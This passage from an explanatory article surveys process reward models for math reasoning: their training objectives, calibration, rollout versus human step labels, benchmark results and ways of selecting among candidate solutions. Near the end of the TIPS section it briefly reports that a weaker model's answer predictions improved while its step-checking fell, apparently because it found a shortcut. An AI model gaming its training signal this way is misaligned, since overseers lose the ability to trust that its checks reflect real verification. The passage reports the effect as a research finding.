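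When choosing among 128 solutions on MATH500, the method scored 56.6% against an ordinary PRM's 54.6% when both PRMs started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and 50.6% against 47.6% when both started from Llama-3.1-8B. The gains were larger in beam search, where the PRM compares unfinished solutions and the search extends only the best. With the largest search, accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 58.0% to 63.0%. The ordinary PRM followed the Math-Shepherd recipe, and Li and Li note that data made this way typically marks every step after the first error as wrong. Some of the gain may therefore come from dropping that rule, which PRM800K never used.

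This method's scores are also more comparable across problems. Zhang and colleagues pooled solutions to different MATH500 problems and measured how well each PRM put the correct ones at the top, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.801, the ordinary PRM 0.781 and the ranking PRM 0.776. It makes sense that the ranking PRM scored lowest, because its loss only compares steps within one solution.

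A weakness of the objective is that it treats every step of a solution as correct if the final answer is right. It therefore trains the PRM, like the ORM, to accept flawed solutions that reach the right answer, which are common on hard problems.

### Comparing two candidate steps

Another option is to compare alternative next steps from the same point. This uses the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that ordinary RLHF applies to whole answers. If $s$ is the problem plus the steps so far, and $a$ and $a'$ are two candidate steps, then

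$$P(a \succ a' \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a) - r(s,a')\big)$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the candidate that the human preferred. With scores of 1.2 and −0.4, the probability is 0.83 and the loss 0.18.

Ratings of alternatives at the same step can supply such pairs. In the greatest-common-factor example from PRM800K, pairing each of the three neutral versions of line 3 with each of the two negative ones gives six comparisons.

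The drawback is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two candidates' scores. Scores of 11.2 and 9.6 give the same loss as 1.2 and −0.4, so a score has no fixed meaning from one point in a solution to the next. Nothing in the objective justifies multiplying these scores or using a cut-off to decide whether a step is wrong. If both candidates are bad, training still raises the score of the less bad one relative to the other.

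Li and Li's results give some indirect evidence on whether comparison alone helps. Their method builds on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. Without a margin, a full ranking of the steps did worse than cross-entropy on solutions from all three models they tested, though it used slightly less training data. For MetaMath-Mistral-7B, the result was 33.0% against 42.0% for cross-entropy. However, they ranked steps at different positions in one solution, and alternatives at the same position might behave differently.

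### Writing out a check before judging

The PRMs described so far go straight to a score. A PRM can instead write out a check of the step and then give a verdict, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes as "think" and then "judge". Many papers call these generative PRMs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, write the two approaches side by side, with $v_t$ for the written check of step $t$:

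$$\text{direct: } \hat r_t = P(\text{Yes}\mid s_t,a_t) \qquad\quad \text{with a check: } \hat r_t = P(\text{Yes}\mid s_t,a_t,v_1,\dots,v_t)$$

The training objective is ordinary next-token prediction on example checks and their verdicts. Human labels supply the verdicts but not the checks.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, solve this by using human labels to filter checks written by a model. They prompted QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, to check solutions from PRM800K one step at a time. They kept a check only if its verdict on every step matched the human label, its format was right and it was not too long. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which used about 8,000 human step labels, and fine-tuned several reasoning models on these checks to produce ThinkPRM.

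ThinkPRM outperformed an ordinary PRM trained from the same starting model on about 712,000 PRM800K labels. It led by up to 8 points on ProcessBench in F1, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. It also led by about 5 points in beam search on MATH problems, 8 on physics questions and 4.5 on programming. Several of these tests were small. The MATH set had 100 problems and the physics set 86, so those leads amount to about five and seven problems.

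The saving in labels depends on starting from a model that can already reason at length. Without fine-tuning, such models were unreliable checkers. They sometimes solved the problem instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and changing a few words of the instructions could change F1 by 3 or 4 points. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples mostly fixed these issues.

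Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether the step labels mattered. They built a second training set by keeping any check whose final verdict matched whether the solution's answer was right, regardless of what it had concluded about the other steps. That set had 128,000 checks, almost twice the first set's 65,000, but produced a substantially worse PRM. So human step labels still help when a model writes its own checks, because they remove checks that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

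GenPRM adds a program to each check. The model writes an analysis of the step, then code to test it, and sees the output before giving a verdict. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 23,000 examples with rollout labels, after discarding about half of their data because a second model disagreed with the labels. Their ProcessBench results separate the value of the check from the value of the data:

| 7-billion-parameter PRM, same training problems and labels | Average F1 |
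|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 60.0 |
| Written check and code | 75.2 |
| Written check and code, average of eight attempts | 80.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the written analysis. A version trained and run without code reached 78.8 with eight attempts. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model not specifically trained as a PRM, scored 87.9 in the same evaluation. These figures date from April 2025, so they are better evidence for the value of written analysis than for what current models can do.

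The format can also provide the solution score. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the model judges each step and then the whole solution, so the step scores don't have to be combined by taking their product or minimum.

Written checks are slower and can distort the scores. ThinkPRM's checks are typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, whereas an ordinary PRM needs one pass over the solution. Khalifa and colleagues also report that scores cluster near 0 and 1, and that once the model has labelled one step incorrect, it is more likely to label later steps incorrect. Later scores then partly repeat the earlier verdict, so their meaning shifts from conditional towards cumulative.

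A 2026 method takes its scores from inside a model instead of from any written judgement. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, use a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks and sends each token to a few of them. Their score $C_i$ for step $i$ is high when the model's routing probabilities concentrate on the chosen networks and vary little within the step. They then train an ordinary PRM $f$ to reproduce it by minimising the squared error:

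$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(f(x^{(n)}, s^{(n)}_{\le i_n}) - C^{(n)}_{i_n}\big)^2$$

Here $x$ is the problem and $s_{\le i}$ is the solution up to step $i$. Averaged over six benchmarks, the PRM beat its strongest competitor by 1.4 to 1.7 points, depending on the model it guided. The competing PRMs also used automatic labels, so the result isn't evidence about human labels. Deng and colleagues rescale the routing measures within each solution, so even a flawless solution has a lowest-scoring step. This works for their purpose of choosing a step to rewrite, but the scores can't show whether a step is wrong.

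### Calibration and uncertainty

A PRM is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the steps it scores at 0.8 are correct. Lightman and colleagues noticed that their large PRM slightly favoured positive labels. When they used it to label data for smaller models, they corrected for this by counting a step as wrong if the PRM assigned the "negative" label a probability above 20%.

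*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out that choosing the best solution requires only the right order, so calibration makes no difference to it. This is true of the final score, but if that score is the product of the step scores, calibrating the steps can change which solution wins. For example, if one solution has step scores of 0.9 and 0.9 and another has 0.99 and 0.8, the products are 0.81 and 0.79, and the first wins. If recalibration raises only the 0.8, to 0.85, the second solution's product becomes 0.84 and it wins, although the order of the step scores hasn't changed. If the final score is the minimum step score instead, recalibration that preserves the order of the step scores can't change the winner.

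Park and colleagues tested calibration against a different quantity, the chance that a particular language model will reach the right answer from a given point. They estimated it by having the model finish the solution many times. Their main measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between prediction and reality:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average prediction in bin } b - \text{success rate in bin } b\big|$$

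Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used open PRM, was overconfident, especially with weak models and hard problems. On MATH500, its error was 0.10 for a strong model and 0.28 for a weak one. On harder problems from the AIME competition, the error reached 0.51 for one model.

A PRM fitted to human labels could be perfectly calibrated about whether steps are correct and still show this overconfidence, because a step can be correct even when the model writing the solution is too weak to finish the problem. The PRM's input also doesn't identify that model.

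To correct the scores, Park and colleagues replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate. For quantile $\beta$, with prediction $\hat r$ and measured success rate $\tilde p$, the loss is

$$\beta\,\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, predicting too high is penalized nine times as heavily as predicting too low by the same amount, so the output becomes a cautious lower estimate. The new layer was trained on 500 MATH questions and used the median as its main prediction. It cut the 0.51 error to 0.07 and the 0.28 error to 0.09. Some of the AIME improvements are less impressive than they look, because a model that almost never succeeds is easy to predict. Always predicting zero would have done well for the weakest model, which solved 0.4% of AIME problems.

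Calibrated scores are useful for deciding how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, reaching at least one right solution with probability $C$ takes about

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts. For $C = 0.99$, that is 7 attempts if $p$ is 0.5 and 44 if $p$ is 0.1. A PRM that reports 0.5 when the truth is 0.1 would stop at 7, which are enough only about half the time. In the experiment with the weakest model on MATH500, the original PRM stopped after about one attempt per problem and accuracy was 22.8%. The calibrated version used about 41 on average and reached 46.2%, close to the 47.6% from always generating 64.

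*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) replaces the separate quantile estimates with a single curve that always rises, so the 10% estimate cannot exceed the 90% one. The paper reports substantially better calibration than quantile regression, but only for PRMs that already rank solutions reliably.

For PRMs that write out checks, disagreement between repeated checks is a natural measure of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) sampled ten checks of each step, combined the probabilities of the two verdicts and computed the entropy. The entropy is zero when all the checks firmly agree and highest when they split evenly. They tested this on 1,152 human-labelled steps from PRM800K, using a 72-billion-parameter mathematical model prompted to act as a judge.

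The measure scored 0.68 at separating the judge's right verdicts from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best competing method scored 0.66. The judge was right on about 79% of steps. Marking every step as correct would have been more accurate, since 89% of the steps contained no error, but it would have found no mistakes.

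## Step labels made without people, and how they compare

Most PRMs since PRM800K have learned from step labels that a program or another model produced. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the main reason is the cost of human labeling. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that this cost grows with the length of the reasoning, and that people checking problems at or above their own level may need a model's help to find the errors.

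Human labellers judge whether a step is correct. Many automatic labels instead estimate whether the solution is likely to reach the right final answer, so the two kinds of label can differ considerably.

### Counting right answers

The most common substitute is the rollout label, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Math-Shepherd*. It needs only problems with known answers. Labelling one step works like this:

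1. Cut the solution off after that step.
2. Have a language model, called the completer, finish it $k$ times.
3. Compare each final answer with the answer key and count the right ones.
4. Convert the count $c$ into a label.

The soft label is the success rate, $c/k$. The hard label is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds and 0 if none does.

In Math-Shepherd, Wang, Li and colleagues labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems by having a 7-billion-parameter completer try eight times to finish the solution from each step. They trained their PRM on the hard labels. When the PRM chose among 256 solutions to each MATH500 problem, it beat an ORM by 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on which model wrote the solutions. So rollout labels are useful for picking right answers.

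There are other ways to convert the count. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, derive a label that, for a success rate $p$, works out as

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\big(1-p+p\,e^{\eta}\big)$$

This formula gives a value close to the soft label when $\eta$ is small and close to the hard label when it is large. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1, while the formula gives 0.48 with $\eta=2$ and 0.86 with $\eta=10$. The paper reports best-of-N gains of about 1 point on GSM8K and 2 to 3 on MATH. But all these labels depend only on how many attempts succeed, so none of them adds information about whether the step itself is right.

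Rollouts take a lot of computing. The same project made 16 attempts from each of about 1.5 million steps, or about 24 million completions for one dataset. Tree-search methods reduce the computing needed. OmegaPRM, which Luo and colleagues at Google described in 2024, finds the first error by binary search. It starts with several attempts from the middle of a solution with a wrong answer. If any attempt reaches the right answer, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. A 16-step solution then needs about four rounds of attempts instead of 16. OmegaPRM also keeps the completions as branches of a tree, so it can search those for errors too. The binary search assumes that no attempt will succeed once a solution has gone wrong.

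### Why success differs from correctness

That assumption can fail. Suppose a solution to the greatest-common-factor problem above contains the false line $200{,}000 = 2^9 \cdot 5^4$. A strong completer may multiply this out, see that it gives 320,000, and factor the number again. Now suppose another solution has the correct line, $2^6 \cdot 5^5$, but a weak completer always counts five factors of 5 in 20! instead of four. It then answers 200,000 every time instead of 40,000. With $k = 8$, the labels might be:

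| Step | Completer | Right answers | Soft label | Hard label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False factorisation | Strong, often repairs it | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 | Incorrect |
| False factorisation | Weak, never repairs it | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | Incorrect |
| Correct factorisation | Weak, fails later | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | Correct |

The false step gets a better label than the correct one. Its label also changes from 1 to 0 when the completer changes. A rollout label measures the chance of success under one policy, whereas a human label is a judgement of correctness. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction, and argue that training a PRM on rollout labels largely turns it into a value model, their term for a model that predicts future success.

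Making more attempts reduces random error, which is large when $k$ is 8, but does not remove this bias. If the true chance of success from a step is 0.1, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 57% of the time, so the hard label is close to a coin flip. For a step with a true chance of 0.5, the soft label has a standard error of 0.18.

### Rewarding the chance of success or the change in it

Rollouts can supply two different step rewards. One is the chance of success after the step, and the other is how much the step changed that chance. Reinforcement learning has standard names for both. For a policy $\mu$, let $V^\mu(s)$ be the expected future reward from state $s$, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ the expected future reward after taking step $a$ there. The advantage is the difference:

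$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

If the only reward is for a correct final answer, $Q$ is the probability of reaching that answer after taking a given step. The soft rollout label estimates $Q$, and subtracting the previous step's label from it estimates the step's advantage.

Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage as the step reward preserves the optimal policy, whichever policy $\mu$ it comes from, and that using $Q$ may not. Their proof relies on the performance-difference lemma:

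$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. Since $J(\mu)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the policy that collects the most advantage also has the highest real reward.

Suppose a written solution's chance of success is 0.5 at the start and 0.6, 0.2 and 1 after each of three steps. The changes are +0.1, −0.4 and +0.8, which add up to 0.5. Every correct solution to that problem has the same total, and every wrong one has a total of −0.5. The chances after each step add up to 1.8, and a solution could raise that sum by adding harmless steps while its chance of success was high.

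$Q$ can fail even when every solution has the same length, as their counterexample shows. Each solution in it has two steps, and the first leads to state $b$ or state $c$. From $b$, the second step earns 1 or 0, and from $c$ it earns 2/3 or 1/2. The policy $\mu$ always picks the worse second step, so under $\mu$, state $b$ is worth 0 and state $c$ is worth 1/2.

| Path | Real reward | Sum of $Q^\mu$ | Sum of $A^\mu$ |
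|---|---|---|---|
| $b$, better second step | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| $b$, worse second step | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| $c$, better second step | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| $c$, worse second step | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

Summing $Q$ ranks $c$ highest, and choosing $c$ loses a third of the available reward. The sum counts the reward expected from $c$ twice, once on arrival and again at the second step. The sum of advantages equals the real reward exactly, because $J(\mu)$ is 0 here.

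In practice, a reward model only estimates the advantage. Let $\varepsilon$ be its root-mean-square error on the data, and suppose training gets within $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ of the best possible policy for the estimated rewards. The resulting policy then falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$$

where $C$ is large if some policy often takes steps that are rare in the data.

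The theorem is of limited help with solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, which are the motivation for process supervision. Advantages preserve the original objective, so if that objective is to match the answer key, the best policy is one that reaches right answers, whether or not its reasoning is sound. A false step that the completer always repairs leaves the chance of success unchanged, so its advantage is zero. The advantage is also noisier than $Q$ because it is the difference between two estimates. With eight attempts at each point and a chance of success near 0.5, the standard error rises from 0.18 to 0.25.

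Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, developed the best-known practical version. It involves a second policy, called the prover. Writing $p_t$ for the chance of success after step $t$, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, give the reward as

$$r_t = p_t^{\pi} + \alpha\,\big(p_t^{\mu} - p_{t-1}^{\mu}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress. Ordinary reinforcement learning already weights each step by the first term, so the progress term is the new part. The choice of prover matters more in practice than the theorem suggests. A prover that always succeeds, or never does, records no progress at any step.

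### Two tests for finding errors

ProcessBench, a human-labelled test from Zheng and colleagues, has become the usual way to compare these labels. Given a solution, a model must identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. The test has 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half of the solutions reach the right answer. A PRM's answer is the first step it scores below a cut-off, often 0.5.

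The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, $a$ on flawed solutions and $b$ on sound ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The F1 score heavily penalises a PRM that marks every step correct. On Omni-MATH, a PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 95.0% of the sound solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors, for an F1 of 7.7.

PRMBench tests finer distinctions. According to Wu, a language model introduced errors into solutions and people then checked them. The errors fall into three groups: simplicity (such as redundant steps), soundness (such as contradictory steps), and sensitivity (such as missing conditions). The solutions come from PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) leaves out every PRM trained on that dataset. PRMBench is therefore poorly suited to comparing human labels with their replacements.

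Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, ran the most direct comparison. They trained PRMs on human labels, rollout labels, or a model judge's verdicts on each step, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They then tested the PRMs on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection across seven sets of problems.

| Training labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average |
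|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, own data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was best at finding errors and used the least data. It also did best on Olympiad problems, although its training set, PRM800K, covers only MATH. PRMs trained on rollout labels did best on easy problems but fell far behind on hard ones. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the team's own rollouts reported errors in nearly half of the solutions that had none. This fits the bias described above, since a completer often fails to reach the right answer from a correct step when the problem is hard.

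The order is different for best-of-8, where the team's own rollout labels came first. This makes sense because best-of-8 and rollout labels both measure right answers. But the differences are small, and none of the PRMs beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2.

Only the judge and the team's own rollouts labelled the same solutions, so the cleanest result is that judge labels did better than rollout labels. Some of the human labels' lead may be due to PRM800K's solutions, which came from a different model and covered different problems. Some may also be due to the test, because the task in ProcessBench is to find the first error, as PRM800K's labellers did.

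Combining the two automatic methods worked much better than using rollouts alone. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the first error was. This kept about 40% of the data, and the resulting PRM roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. The two methods plausibly make different mistakes, since a judge misses errors it does not understand, and rollouts miss errors that the completer can repair. Hard and soft labels did about equally well on 3 million unfiltered samples, but hard labels did much better on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering.

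### Other sources of step labels

**Formal planning problems** provide exact labels. Pisano and Navigli used puzzles and transport tasks written in PDDL, a formal language for planning, in which a program can work out the consequences of every action. They generated 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems and gave each one of five rewards:

- 0 if the action is impossible
- 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable
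- 0.5 if the best plan afterwards has to return to an earlier state
- 0.75 if it is valid but not part of any best plan
- 1 if it is part of a best plan

These rewards therefore measure efficiency as well as validity. Adding the planning data raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.0 for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, but only from 60.6 to 62.9 for one trained on PRM800K, whose F1 on Omni-MATH fell slightly. The PRM800K version gained more outside mathematics. Its average F1 on the non-mathematical parts of MR-Ben, which cover subjects such as physics, medicine and logic, rose from 27.6 to 33.5.

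**Contrastive likelihoods** replace rollouts with a calculation. Lee and colleagues measure how much a step raises a model's probability of the right answer $A$, compared with its effect on $M$ plausible wrong answers $\tilde A_m$. For problem $q$ and step $s_i$, the label is

$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A\mid q,s_i)}{p(A\mid q)} \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)}$$

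If a step raises the right answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and halves that of each wrong answer, the label is 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79. Without the second term, which covers the wrong answers, the resulting PRM ranked correct steps above incorrect ones less often than chance.

Making these labels took 16% of the time and 2% of the generated text that rollouts needed. Lee and colleagues trained PRMs on 80,000 solutions with each kind of label. Average F1 on ProcessBench was 27.7 with rollout labels, 34.6 with contrastive labels and 36.6 with Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards. Using rollouts for the first step and contrastive labels for the rest gave 36.8. The progress-reward result gives some practical support for rewarding change, though those labels also used a second model. All the scores are low, even though the team chose each cut-off to maximise F1 on the test data.

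**Implicit PRMs** have no step labels at all. Yuan and colleagues, who developed the idea in 2024, train an ORM whose score for a whole solution is the log-ratio between a trained model and its starting point. Because a language model's log-probability is a sum over tokens, that score splits into one part per step:

$$r_t = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid q, s_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})\big]$$

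Here $q$ is the problem, $s_t$ is step $t$, $s_{<t}$ is all the steps before it, $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting point. Training constrains only the total, so the step that contains the error may not get a low value. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, retrained an implicit PRM on 197,000 solutions, and it reached an F1 of only 41.5.

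**Unsupervised PRMs** do without answer keys as well. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, insert a plus or minus after each step and read off the probability that a language model gives to each mark. The score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$\mathcal{S}(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}$$

One method has a language model score several solutions together, so the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. It then trains a PRM to find the error positions with the highest joint score. This can reward the PRM for putting the error in the same place in every solution, so the method includes a correction. The trained PRM reached an average F1 of about 48, against 37 for the same language model scoring one solution at a time.

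On best-of-8, it averaged 60.1% over three sets of problems. A PRM that the team trained on the same solutions with their human labels scored 60.0%. All ten PRMs in that comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so best-of-8 scores barely distinguish good step labels from bad ones here.

### Step checking learned from final answers

Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, trains a PRM to read a solution, write out its reasoning, label each step and then predict whether the final answer is right. Reinforcement learning rewards only that prediction, so the step labels receive no direct feedback. Training still encourages the model to check the steps, because doing so helps it predict correctly.

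They support this with an inequality:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is how much information the written check $Z$ contains about the true step labels $Y$ beyond what is in $R$, the model's internal representation before writing. $D$ is whether the solution is right. The first term on the right is large if the model cannot tell before writing whether the solution is right. The second is small if the model's prediction error rate $P_e$ is low. The third is small if the true step labels nearly determine $D$.

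That third condition is doubtful on hard problems, where many right answers follow from flawed reasoning. TIPS still did well on them, and its best version reached an F1 of 80.0 on Omni-MATH. The starting model could already check steps fairly well, and training may mostly have made it do so more reliably. Two other results fit this explanation. A version that labeled steps without writing any reasoning improved by only 0.7 points. With a weaker starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, predictions of the final answer kept improving while F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell, apparently because the model had found a shortcut.

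The gains were also smaller for AI agents that use tools. On AgentProcessBench, accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for the model that had done best in mathematics. Agents often fail because they leave something out, and then there may be no wrong step to find.

### Scores in 2026

The starting model has a large effect on ProcessBench scores, so comparisons are fairest within a group:

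| Starting model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Human, two classes | 56.5 |
| | Human, three levels | 60.6 |
| | Human and planning problems | 62.9 |
| | Rollouts and a model judge | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None, prompted as a judge | 63.8 |
| | Final answers, implicit PRM | 41.5 |
| | Rollouts, corrected for noise | 61.7 |
| | Final answers, TIPS | 77.7 |
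| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None, prompted as a judge | 60.3 |
| | Final answers, TIPS | 85.2 |

In the first group, a PRM from Zhang and colleagues that combined rollouts with a judge beat every version trained on human labels. It used a large unpublished dataset, so its lead reflects the amount of data as well as its quality. The two rows that use only human labels share a dataset. Pisano and Navigli gained about 4 points by treating "neutral" as a level between good and bad instead of counting it as good, and by predicting the level as a number.

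In the second group, two of the trained PRMs did worse than the same model with no PRM training. Both output scores directly, whereas the untrained model could reason in writing before scoring. This suggests that a PRM's ability to write out its checks now matters at least as much as where its labels come from.

General models also do well when prompted as judges. Fan and colleagues report scores of 87.9 for o1-mini, 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Claude-4.7-Opus. The lead of o1-mini, a much older reasoning model, is odd, so the prompts and reasoning settings probably matter a great deal.

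Some recent evidence favours keeping step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested several PRMs on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale step supervision, did best, while a PRM trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1. The paper concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors. However, these annotations need not be human, since Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's labels came from rollouts and a judge model.

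The highest PRMBench score that Pisano and Navigli report is 67.5, for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with added planning data. This score is the average of an F1 of 90.9 on correct steps and 44.2 on incorrect ones, so even this PRM was poor at catching errors. Lee and colleagues report 60.7 for their best PRM, but the two papers may not compute the score the same way.

ProcessBench scores may soon be of little use for judging which PRM is better. Its experts disagreed often enough that some of its labels are probably wrong, and at an F1 of 85 or more, those errors could account for part of the gap to a perfect score.

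## Choosing among candidate solutions with step scores

The safest use of a PRM is to choose among solutions from a fixed policy, because a scoring mistake can lead to one wrong answer but can't make the policy worse. Both founding experiments tested PRMs this way, and their results seemed to conflict on whether step labels were worth the effort.

### Picking, voting, searching and abstaining

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring solution. The main alternative, majority voting (also called self-consistency), doesn't require a reward model. It takes the most common final answer among the N solutions, which works because wrong solutions often reach different answers.

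Weighted voting combines the two. If solution $i$ ends in answer $a_i$ and has score $s_i$, the chosen answer is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} s_i$$

Uesato and colleagues then output the highest-scoring solution among those that reach that answer.

Suppose a policy writes six solutions to the greatest-common-factor problem from earlier, whose right answer is 40,000:

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
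|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 40,000 | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting picks 320,000 because that mistake is common. Best-of-N picks 200,000 because the PRM overrated one solution. Weighted voting picks the correct answer. Both kinds of voting need final answers that a program can match, so unlike best-of-N, they can't choose between proofs or essays.

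A PRM can also guide a search through unfinished solutions, as in the beam search described earlier. Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) runs several beam searches separately, so they don't all converge on one approach.

Using step scores to guide search has had mixed results. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues used a reward model to choose after every step instead of choosing between whole solutions, and final-answer error rose by 1 to 2 points. One likely reason is that a correct step may not help solve the problem, and a PRM trained only on correctness isn't trained to give such a step a low score.

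Gadetsky and colleagues found that DVTS guided by their unsupervised PRM beat best-of-N by 2.8 points for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but lowered accuracy for larger models. Perhaps a weak policy rarely finishes a solution without help, while a stronger one loses more from the reduced variety of candidates.

Another approach is to repair a finished solution. Deng and colleagues find its lowest-scoring step, keep the steps before it and have the model rewrite the rest, repeating until the answer stops changing or they reach a limit. With the routing scores described earlier, this method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 4.5 to 4.8 points over a single attempt and beat the best competing method by 1.2 to 1.9 points.

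Finally, a system can abstain, meaning it gives no answer when even the chosen solution scores below some threshold.

### Uesato and colleagues on grade-school problems

The DeepMind team fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on the human-written solutions in GSM8K and sampled 96 solutions to each of the 1,319 test problems. They chose between these by majority voting or by weighted voting with one of the two reward models. Uesato and colleagues report these errors:

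| How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answer | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 41.1% | Not reported |
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models clearly beat majority voting, but the difference between them is tiny. The PRM's 0.7-point lead on final answers is about nine problems. The 0.9-point lead on trace error is about two of the 200 solutions rated per method, far less than the disagreement between raters. The human labels were used only to adjust a copy of the ORM, but they did beat cheaper step labels made by matching intermediate numbers, which gave a final-answer error of 15.9%.

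More surprisingly, the ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the kind of label it was trained on, whether the final answer was right. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally and comparing it with the solution's answer.

Part of this could be because the ORM scores each line before seeing later ones. If a solution goes wrong at line 5, the ORM's training label for line 1 is "incorrect", even though nothing in line 1 reveals the later mistake. The best prediction is therefore "correct", which matches the human label. But reading order can't be the whole explanation, because the team found similar results when they compared only the final step. The fall in trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% also suggests that the ORM's scores reflected the reasoning,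 since trace error counts only solutions with right answers.

On GSM8K, a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct learned much of what it would have learned from human labels on each step. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other domains, where wrong steps may lead to right answers more often.

Abstaining on the 30% of problems with the lowest PRM scores cut the error rate on answered problems from 14.1% to 2.7%. Out of 1,000 problems, the system would answer 700 and get about 19 wrong, instead of answering all 1,000 and getting 141 wrong. However, the 300 skipped problems would include about 178 that it would have got right. Skipping half of the problems cut the error rate to 1.5%. Using ORM scores to skip 30% also reduced the error rate about fivefold, so this benefit doesn't depend on step labels either.

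### Lightman and colleagues on competition problems

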